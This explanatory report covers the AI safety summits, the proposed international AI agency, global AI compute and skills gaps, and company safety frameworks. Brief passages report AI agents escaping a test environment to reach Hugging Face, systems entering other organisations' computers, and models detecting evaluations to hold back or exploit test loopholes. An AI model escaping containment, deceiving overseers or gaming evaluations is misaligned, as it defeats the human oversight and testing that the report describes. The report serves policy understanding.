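# The AI safety summits, the proposed international AI agency, and AI for development

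## Background: safety, development and the bodies involved

At the AI safety summits, governments, AI companies and researchers discuss the dangers of the most capable AI systems. Britain hosted the first, at Bletchley Park, in November 2023. The proposed international AI agency would be a permanent organisation that sets rules for such systems and checks that states or companies follow them. Proposals usually model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and also helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. AI for development is a separate effort to give poorer countries access to AI and the means to use it.

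### Why 2023 produced both a summit and calls for an agency

The San Francisco company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that it reached 100 million users in two months, while printed books took more than fifty years to spread across Europe.

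Within half a year some of the people building such systems were publicly warning about them. On 22 May 2023 three of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They thought the most powerful projects would eventually need oversight from "something like an IAEA". Eight days later the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories named in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

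Guterres said on 12 June 2023 that the alarm about AI was loudest from its developers (*Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*). According to the Australian broadcaster SBS, he also said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that "only member states can create it".

No international body could check whether the warnings were right. Several already worked on AI, but none of them examined the most capable models before release. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a briefing paper for Bletchley, lists the OECD, the Council of Europe and two smaller groupings, and leaves misinformation, bias and job losses to existing processes like these. In *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*, given a week before the summit, Sunak complained that only the developers tested the safety of AI, and said governments should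 not rely on them "marking their own homework".

A summit is a much faster answer to that problem than an agency. One willing government can call a summit, and Britain announced its own in June 2023 and held it five months later. An agency needs states to negotiate its powers, budget and membership, so it is not very surprising that the summit came first and the agency is still a proposal. In the opinion essay *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) points out that there is still no multilateral body whose technical staff can examine a laboratory's work. British and American government testers have access to frontier models under voluntary agreements with the companies, and Accascina asks why the other 191 UN member states should go without the same assurance.

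### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In 2023 these included OpenAI's GPT-4, and by mid-2026 they included Anthropic's Mythos 5.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do and how it behaves. Some evaluations resemble exams. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Others test for dangerous abilities, for instance by giving a model a practice computer network and recording whether it can break in. The UN panel, made up of 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly, warns that models may recognise a test and hold back, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust.

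An AI safety institute is a government body that runs such evaluations and studies the risks. Britain launched one at Bletchley. Its first task was to set up ways to test new models "before they launch", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. It is now called the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

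Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, supplied in practice by warehouses holding many thousands of specialised chips. Verification means outsiders checking that a state or company is doing what it agreed to do, as when an inspector compares the number of chips in a data centre with the number its owner declared. Capacity building means helping a country gain the skills, data, compute and institutions it needs to use and oversee AI, for example by placing a regulator's engineer at a foreign safety institute for a year.

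### The first aim: preventing serious harm

Safety-centred initiatives try to prevent three kinds of harm. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do damage, for example to prepare a biological attack or a cyberattack. An accident is unintended damage caused by a fault in the system or its set-up. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop it. The UK government chose misuse and loss of control as the subjects for the Bletchley summit.

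Loss of control was largely a prediction in 2023, but by 2026 there had been actual incidents. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (2026) describes several involving AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. During an evaluation in July, OpenAI's agents escaped the closed environment meant to hold them and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's scientific panel called this one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of a path to losing control. Anthropic reported that a configuration error had given systems under evaluation access to the internet, and that the systems then entered other organisations' computers. That case began as an ordinary accident, but what the systems did next looks more like loss of control, and the line between the two is probably not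 sharp. All of these incidents happened in testing, before the systems reached customers.

### The second aim: closing the gap between countries

Development-centred initiatives start from the fact that a few countries hold most of what AI requires. The United Nations panel reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese ones 35 and all others 13. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Africa and Latin America together have about 3%, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide*, and only 32 countries host specialised AI data centres.

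These numbers separate two countries from everybody else, France and Japan included. The gap between rich and poor countries is a different matter. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations*, from 2025, measures it by income group:

| Measure | High-income | Upper-middle | Lower-middle | Low-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world co-location data-centre capacity, June 2025 | 77% | 18% | 5% | under 0.1% |
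| People who use the internet, 2024 | 93% | 81% | 54% | 27% |
| People with basic digital skills, 2023 | 66% | 38% | 21% | under 5% |
| People with intermediate digital skills, 2023 | 57% | 26% | 13% | 3% |
| People with advanced digital skills, 2023 | under 10% | 3.5% | 1.6% | under 1% |
| Internet users who used ChatGPT, April 2025 | 24% | 5.8% | 4.7% | 0.7% |

Co-location centres rent space to many customers, so the first row is only a rough guide to AI compute. The last row understates the gap because it counts only people who are online. About 22% of the whole population uses ChatGPT in high-income countries, compared with about 0.2% in low-income ones. The upper-middle-income figure is low partly because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, has newer figures for internet use in 2025: 94% in high-income countries and 23% in low-income ones.

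The gap in generative AI use between the Global North and the Global South is growing in percentage points but has hardly changed as a ratio. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates from the company's own usage data that 27.5% of working-age people in the North used generative AI in early 2026, against 15.4% in the South. That is a difference of 12.1 percentage points, up from 9.8 in the first half of 2025. Over the same period, the ratio between the two rates rose only from about 1.75 to about 1.8. Use is therefore growing at nearly the same proportional rate in both regions, but from a much lower base in the South.

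The World Bank finds that three to four times as much talent leaves countries such as Bangladesh, Lebanon, Nigeria and Ukraine as enters them. The United Nations panel says that even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to follow the technology. It also cites a UN count of 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

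People speak more than 7,000 languages, but AI development and testing cover only a small fraction of them. More than half of open-source training data sets are in English. The problem is shrinking fast for widely spoken languages. In Microsoft's figures, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 87% on a hard general-knowledge test in Japanese and 85% in English. The same is not true of languages with little digital text, where the aim of development also conflicts with the aim of safety. The United Nations panel reports that models give unsafe answers more readily in these languages than in English, and safeguards may miss local forms of misuse, such as a mobile-money scam in an East African language.

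A country can have access to AI without controlling it. In June 2026 a US government directive told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Biometric Update reports that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, protect a country against such cut-offs, and users can adapt them to local needs. But users can also remove their safeguards, and the developer cannot see or stop misuse. Policies for safety and policies for development can therefore conflict.

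### Declarations, commitments, treaties and agencies

The initiatives differ mainly in what they oblige anyone to do. A declaration is a political statement by governments that creates no legal duty. The countries at Bletchley agreed one on the summit's first day, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Governments have a reputational reason to keep to a declaration, but a new government can ignore it.

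A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company can usually drop without breaking any law. The arrangement at Bletchley for testing models before release was one such commitment. Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says* reported that Sunak thought binding requirements would probably be necessary later, but that it was time to move quickly without laws.

A treaty legally binds the states that ratify it. Most of the world's states, for example, have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But a treaty alone does not provide anyone to check compliance. A standing agency, with permanent staff, a budget and powers agreed by its members, can do this among other jobs. The IAEA is the standard example.

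In September 2026 Norway and Finland called for an international institution that could set standards and help with verification, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The appeal does not itself create an agency, and it is legally no stronger than the Bletchley text. Diario de Pernambuco's *Grupo de países quer criar um órgão de supervisão global da IA* (2026) reports 22 signatories, not including the United States or China.

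Five bodies recur in what follows:

- The UN General Assembly gives each of the 193 member states one vote, and its resolutions are mostly recommendations.
- The UN Security Council has 15 members, is responsible for international peace and security, and can bind all UN members, though any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a decision.
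- The G7 is a yearly meeting of the leaders of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the European Union.
- The G20 is a wider forum of 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union, and includes China, India and Brazil.
- The OECD is a Paris-based organisation of mostly high-income countries that collects statistics and drafts shared policy standards.

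### Timeline, May 2023 to November 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | OpenAI's leaders call for "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence |
| 12 June 2023 | Guterres says he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA |
| 18 July 2023 | The UN Security Council holds its first debate on AI |
| 26 October 2023 | Guterres launches the UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI |
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park |
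| November 2023 | Britain and its partners announce AI for Development funding |
| 21 March 2024 | The General Assembly adopts a US-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI |
| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit |
| 1 July 2024 | The General Assembly adopts a China-led resolution on AI capacity building |
| September 2024 | UN member states adopt the Global Digital Compact |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris |
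| July 2025 | China proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization |
| August 2025 | The General Assembly establishes the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
| 16–20 February 2026 | India AI Impact Summit, New Delhi |
| 1 July 2026 | The scientific panel publishes its preliminary report |
| 6 July 2026 | The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opens in Geneva |
| September 2026 | Norway and Finland propose an international AI body |
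| 23 November 2026 | Guterres addresses the AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados |

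## The Bletchley Park summit of November 2023

### Five objectives and a narrow scope

On 4 September 2023, two months before the summit, the UK government published five objectives for it:

1. a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need to act
2. a process for continuing international work on frontier AI safety
3. measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer
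4. areas for joint safety research, including the evaluation of models and new standards
5. a showcase of how safe development would allow people around the world to use AI for good

The first four of the summit's five objectives are about reducing the risks of frontier AI. The fifth is about benefits, which are supposed to follow from developing AI safely. None of the five addresses poorer countries' lack of compute, data or skills, so Bletchley was mainly a safety initiative with a small international development element.

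The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) explains why the government limited the agenda to misuse and loss of control. It argued that these were the harms most likely to arise at the frontier, and it did not want to duplicate the work of existing bodies on other harms. A short agenda also suited a small two-day meeting. The government left room for some specialised systems with dangerous abilities, because nobody could be sure that the riskiest future systems would be general-purpose.

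Matt Clifford, a technology investor who prepared the summit as one of Sunak's two representatives, explained its timing to MPs a week afterwards, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train. Clifford expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much, and neither governments nor the developers could tell in advance what those models would be able to do. On that view, it was better to hold a small meeting on one subject in November than to wait a year for a large one covering every subject.

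### The guest list and the split on the second day

Clifford planned for about 100 guests, divided roughly between ministers, company heads, academics and civil society. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), he attributed the limit to the size of the venue and the wish for a focused discussion. About 150 people came.

Delegates from 28 countries, including Britain, and from the European Union attended the summit. Three of the countries were African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and two were Latin American (Brazil and Chile). Of the 28, only Rwanda was in the World Bank's low-income group. The UK government's list of confirmed guests also includes 46 academic and civil-society organisations, 40 companies and industry bodies, and seven multilateral organisations. China sent a minister, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent were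 on the list.

On the second day the meeting split into two sessions. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, chaired one for ministers from all 28 countries, including China, and they agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI. Sunak chaired the other, on safety testing, for what Clifford called "like-minded" governments, together with the leading Western AI companies. Ten countries, all high-income, took part (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States), along with the European Union.

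Some press reports suggested that China had refused to sign up to the testing plan. Clifford told the MPs that there had been no disagreement, because Britain had never intended to include China in that session. One reason he gave was that the tests would be intrusive and touch on national security, so they required governments with a long record of security cooperation. The other was that Chinese AI companies had no customers outside China and Western ones had none there.

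The second reason no longer applies. Chinese developers now release open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3, and people in all the countries at Sunak's session can download and run them. The first reason still applies, and it is hard to see how the Bletchley arrangement could have grown to cover these models.

### The Bletchley Declaration

The governments issued their joint text on the first day. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) affirms in general terms that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. It is more specific about frontier AI, which includes the most capable general-purpose models and some specialised systems. The governments identify two sources of danger, deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control, and they are most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They accept that the most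 capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

The declaration's main achievement was probably getting the United States, China and 26 other countries to agree to that sentence. Clifford said that even the definition of frontier AI had been contentious beforehand, and that negotiators had to keep the text fairly general to find common ground with China.

The signatories also list human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content as critically important issues, but their agenda for action covers only frontier risk. Under that agenda, the governments will build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each will develop its own policies in response, allowing for national circumstances and laws. A government could therefore sign the declaration without changing its domestic policies.

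The Bletchley Declaration says developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they should meet through testing, evaluations and other measures. The signatory governments encourage them to be open about how they plan to measure, monitor and reduce dangerous capabilities. But the declaration sets no deadline, no standard for an adequate test and no penalty for companies that ignore it, and it names no authority to which they must report.

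The signatories stress the need to bridge the digital divide. They welcome policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity and use AI for sustainable growth, and they mention health, education and food security among the possible uses. They do not promise money or compute, or assign anyone to organise the help. They are a little more definite on inclusion, resolving to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety and to bring more countries into the cooperation. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

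### The safety-testing statement and the AI Safety Institute

Clifford's case for government testing started from how OpenAI tested GPT-4. The company finished the model in the summer of 2022 and then spent six months testing it, mostly with its own staff. Clifford thought this was responsible but saw two problems with relying on companies to test their own models. They do not know enough about the most extreme biological and cyber threats to test for them properly. And a company with competitors loses sales for every month it spends testing, whereas OpenAI had no serious competitor in chatbots at the time.

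Under the second-day agreement, which the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023), developers remain responsible for testing their own models, while governments accept a growing role in seeing that outsiders also evaluate the frontier models developed in their countries. The tests should take place both before and after a model's release, and should look for capabilities that threaten national security, public safety or society more widely. Governments plan to share results, where they can do so safely, with other countries where the model will be available, and to work towards common methods and, later, common standards. For developing countries, participants promise only that they will look to support testing capabilities there "as appropriate".

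The statement is weak. Governments "plan to" do most of what is in it, and it sets no rule for what should happen when a model does badly in a test. In its summary as chair, the UK government went slightly further than the statement, writing that countries and companies had agreed to state-led testing of the next generation of models before release. Clifford conceded to the MPs that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed that they had agreed in good faith. Three leading laboratories had already promised Britain access to their models that summer.

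The principle was that government testers should have access to a model in the same form as the public. Britain was not asking for every model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. For a chatbot, testers can work through the chat window. If customers will be able to fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), testers should be able to do so too. For an open-weight model, testers need the weights themselves. The companies also agreed not to use the testers' questions in future models.

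This is a sensible way to find out what a malicious customer could do. It matters most for open-weight models because nobody can withdraw a dangerous one after release, as the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) note. It is less useful against loss of control, since a model can cause trouble while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026. Some participants at Bletchley proposed that governments test models earlier, including early in training, but the summit left that idea for later meetings.

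Britain set up the AI Safety Institute to do its own share of the testing. It grew out of a taskforce that the technology investor Ian Hogarth had chaired for about six months. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* describes its mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Emran Mian, the senior official responsible for it, told MPs that it had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and that the government would maintain that level of funding until the end of the decade. Asked whether it was fully up and running, he said that in many ways it was, but that there was definitely more to build. Its researchers had already presented early results at the summit's roundtables, though most had not been peer reviewed.

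The institute was probably the most concrete result of the Bletchley summit. It had staff and a budget, and it could start work without any other country's agreement, though it still needed the companies' permission to examine their models.

### The scientific report and its later editions

Ministers meeting on the second day backed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, and Britain asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Clifford cautiously compared the report to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. Each country at the summit could nominate an expert to an advisory panel, and Britain asked for people without large commercial interests. The report would summarise existing research but not recommend policies.

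One of the MPs, Aaron Bell, worried that a report needing the agreement of 28 people would be out of date at once. Reaching agreement has not been a problem, because the panel only advises and the writers decide what goes in, but keeping up with AI has been. In the first of two short updates in 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025) stated that a single yearly publication could not keep pace with the field.

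| Edition | Date | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | First synthesis, prepared for the Seoul summit |
| First full report | January 2025 | Frontier risks, and also bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | New capabilities and what they mean for risk |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | Technical safeguards and companies' risk management |
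| Second full report | February 2026 | "Emerging risks" at the frontier only |

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the latest edition. More than 30 people wrote it, and over 100 experts contributed. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A combined draft then went to the advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers took up comments where they thought it appropriate. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat, but the British government does not control the report's content.

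Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN nominated members of the panel. The 29 include China, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, but not the United States, which had backed the first full edition. The report can continue without the US government's support, and many of its writers work at American universities. But it is weaker evidence of what governments agree on without the country where most of the leading developers are based.

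The main findings are that AI is improving quickly and that the tests for it work poorly. By the end of 2025, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. In one competition, an agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would help a novice develop biological weapons. This is some evidence that testing before release can change what companies do. But Bengio and colleagues found that such testing had become less reliable, because models more often detected that they were being tested and exploited loopholes in the tests.

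Most companies' safety measures remain voluntary, and governments face what the authors call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Bengio was more direct in an interview, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), saying that AI was advancing much faster than the ability to manage its risks and that it was up to policymakers to act next.

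The 2026 report is already dated. It covers evidence published before December 2025, and it concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. In September 2026 the UN's scientific panel, co-chaired by Bengio, reached a very different view of the Hugging Face breach. Bengio said in the Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it were all present in a real system.

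There is also a dispute about what kind of knowledge the series should collect. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first full edition, objects that that edition's treatment of solutions is mainly technical, and that reliability is not the same as safety. A system can work exactly as its designers intended and still do harm because of how an employer or a hospital uses it. The 2026 edition partly meets this objection with a section on societal resilience, which covers measures such as strengthening critical infrastructure. But it also has a narrower scope, omitting bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, and it leaves many of the broader questions to other efforts, including the UN panel.

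### Criticisms and replies

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak. The Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions, coordinated it with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signatories called the summit a missed opportunity and said it had marginalised the workers and communities whom AI affects most. They wanted governments to deal with existing harms, such as dismissal by an algorithm, unfair profiling for loans and biometric surveillance. They also feared that a few large companies were gaining even more power.

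Others had already made parts of this case. Nine days before the summit, Byline Times (2023) complained that the government had still not said who was coming or what it expected to agree. The technology commentator Stephanie Hare wrote in RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit* that civil society was noticeably absent from the guest list. She thought the four official events held beforehand with the Royal Society and similar bodies could not replace the knowledge of unions, human rights groups and children's organisations.

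Mian replied to the MPs that commentators had "massively oversold" the division between people who care about present harms and those who care about extreme risks. The final guest list partly supports his view. It included the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which work largely on existing harms. But it included no trade unions, and the government had left automation to other forums, so the critics were right about labour.

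Clifford denied that the summit had ignored present harms, and told the MPs that he regarded bias as a safety risk. At a roundtable on AI's integration into society, the institute's staff showed that a model gave less ambitious advice when the questions hinted that the user was working class. Many participants wanted governments to treat current harms as urgently as frontier ones, and the institute's remit included bias and misinformation. The summit did discuss present harms in some depth, but critics could still fairly say that the governments made no new commitment on automated dismissal, loan decisions or surveillance.

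The charge of company influence rests partly on the attendee list. According to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), 20 of the 40 industry bodies on the list had their headquarters in the United States. The second day is a more serious case, because developers met with the governments that were planning to test their products and helped settle the terms. The defence is that only the companies had the models, and governments had no legal power to demand access. Mian added that the institute would reduce the state's reliance on companies' own tests. This is only partly convincing, because government experts can judge a model better than officials without technical training, but a company could still refuse them access under the Bletchley terms.

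Poorer countries had little part in the decisions. Clifford himself said that the place of the Global South had come up repeatedly and remained unresolved. The few companies able to train the largest models were all in the United States, London or China, and he asked whether it was right for them to be so concentrated if the models were as powerful as their makers claimed. The scientific report gave all 28 countries an equal part, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda still have nominees on its panel, but the nominees' role is to comment on a summary of the evidence. No developing country took part in the session on testing, the one that might affect whether a dangerous model was released.

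Nothing agreed at Bletchley was binding. Several participants said that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Some went further and suggested that, in certain circumstances, governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe. Others wanted an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. The governments postponed all of this to the next summits. A treaty was never realistic with five months of preparation and a guest list that included both the United States and China, and insisting on one would probably have meant no agreement at all. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that the focus on long-term risks caused controversy but that the summit made a substantive contribution to global AI governance.

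### The results against the five objectives

Britain largely achieved its goal of a shared understanding. The declaration gave governments a common definition of frontier AI and account of its dangers, and the scientific report has kept the evidence more or less up to date. But participants differed on which risks should come first, and the American withdrawal in 2026 has weakened this shared understanding further.

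**A continuing process.** South Korea and France agreed to host the next two summits. Clifford told the MPs that both had accepted on the understanding that these would be AI safety summits, but he also said the hosts would decide the focus. Britain could not hold later hosts to the original subject, and by 2025 France had dropped "safety" from the title.

AI companies have adopted safety measures, but these are hard to credit to Bletchley alone. Seven companies, including Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, published their safety policies a few days before the summit with the British government's encouragement, but the same seven had already made voluntary commitments to the White House. By 2025, 12 companies were publishing or updating frameworks for managing frontier risks. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the number of companies with such frameworks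 more than doubled that year, but it remains uncertain how well the frameworks work in practice.

Of its objectives, Britain did best on joint research in the short run. It had a working institute from the start, and the United States was setting up its own. Common standards were much further off. Under the testing statement, governments would develop them only "in due course". The science has also become harder since 2023 because models now recognise more often that they are being tested.

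**AI for good** was the least developed of the five. Participants exchanged examples from health, education and climate work and welcomed the UN's AI for Good platform. The one concrete result was an £80 million programme for responsible AI in Africa, which Britain announced with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners. By comparison, Britain alone had set aside £100 million for its safety institute over two financial years.

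## The Seoul summit of May 2024: company commitments and safety institutes

### A wider agenda and two lists of signatories

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after Bletchley. They kept frontier risk on the agenda and added innovation and inclusion. In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

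Leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the declaration on the first day. The ten countries, all high-income, were the same ones that had taken part in Sunak's session on safety testing at Bletchley. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed on a longer statement. This group included Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. China and Brazil had signed at Bletchley but did not sign in Seoul, so after one round the summits lost China, the only serious rival to the United States in frontier AI.

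The ministers were more specific about danger than the Bletchley governments had been. They described two kinds of severe risk. A model might meaningfully help non-state groups make or deliver chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Companies have continued to set their own thresholds.

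On innovation, the ministers want small firms and universities to have easier access to AI resources, and they encourage low-power chips and more efficient models. On inclusion, they promise capacity building, digital literacy and joint research with developing countries. They offer more on development than Bletchley did, but they set no budget or target and name no responsible body. Companies made the firmest promises in Seoul, which were about safety.

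### The eight commitments

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day. Each undertook to publish a safety framework, meaning a policy for handling severe risks from its models, by the French summit in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, has eight numbered clauses. The companies promise to:

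1. assess the risks of a frontier model throughout its life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and monitor how close a model is to crossing one
3. explain which measures will keep the risk below the thresholds, such as changing the model's behaviour or protecting its weights from theft
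4. set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme case, not develop or deploy it at all
5. keep investing in their ability to do all of this, and follow best practice as it emerges
6. assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources inside the company
7. tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information, and share more with their home governments
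8. explain how outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing the risks, if they do

The thresholds and the promise to stop are meant to work together. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models, quotes a fairly clear example from OpenAI's framework. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for example, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent. OpenAI then needs safeguards even while it is still developing the model.

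The fourth commitment is much stronger than anything companies accepted at Bletchley, where they agreed only to let governments test their models. It contains no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. But each company chooses its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and then judges whether a model has crossed them. A company may also change its approach as long as it publishes the change and its reasons, and the text has no penalties.

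The first signatories were:

- **United States:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
- **Canada:** Cohere
- **France:** Mistral AI
- **South Korea:** Naver and Samsung Electronics
- **United Arab Emirates:** G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute
- **China:** Zhipu AI, now also known as Z.ai

According to MLex (2025), Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, bringing the total to 20. Eight of the 20 are headquartered outside the United States and Europe, so the commitments reached further than the leaders' declaration. They also included Chinese companies, although China had not signed the summit's texts. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the most important Chinese developers, never joined, and neither did any company from Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

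### Twelve frameworks from twenty companies

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Nvidia published its framework after the Paris deadline, and xAI had only a draft in February 2025.

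Nine of the 11 American signatories published a framework, but only three of the other nine signatories did (Cohere, G42 and Naver). None of the three Chinese companies in that second group published one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still recorded no published framework for Mistral or Zhipu in mid-2026, more than a year after the deadline.

Some of the 12 published frameworks lack central parts of what the companies promised. METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine of them, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Cohere's framework, for example, concentrates on problems such as malware and discriminatory outputs and sets aside the risk of models acting autonomously, on the grounds that research on it is immature.

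### How outside researchers graded the companies

Two studies have graded the companies in detail, using quite different methods.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the text of the 12 frameworks. The researchers, who work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, took 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria into risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and company governance. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% on one it fully meets. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". The median framework scored 18%.

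The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, looked at companies' conduct as well as their documents. It collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies, using 37 indicators that ranged from tests for dangerous capabilities to the protection of whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded each company, and the institute averaged their grades.

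The table puts the two sets of results together. A dash means that the study did not cover the company.

| Company | Seoul commitments | Framework score, 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | Signed | 33% | C |
| G42 | Signed | 24% | – |
| Meta | Signed | 21% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Signed (as Google) | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | Signed | 18% | – |
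| Amazon | Signed | 18% | – |
| xAI | Signed | 16% | F |
| Nvidia | Signed in 2025 | 16% | – |
| Magic | Signed in 2025 | 11% | – |
| Naver | Signed | 10% | – |
| Cohere | Signed | 8% | – |
| Zhipu AI | Signed | No framework | D- |
| Mistral | Signed | No framework | F |
| Alibaba | Not signed | No framework | D- |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | No framework | F |

The framework scores are low against a standard deliberately set above what any AI company yet meets. Existing industry practice is a more useful comparison: a company that copied the best of it on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, and AI companies could adopt both without any new science. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third, a possible conflict of interest that the researchers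 disclose.

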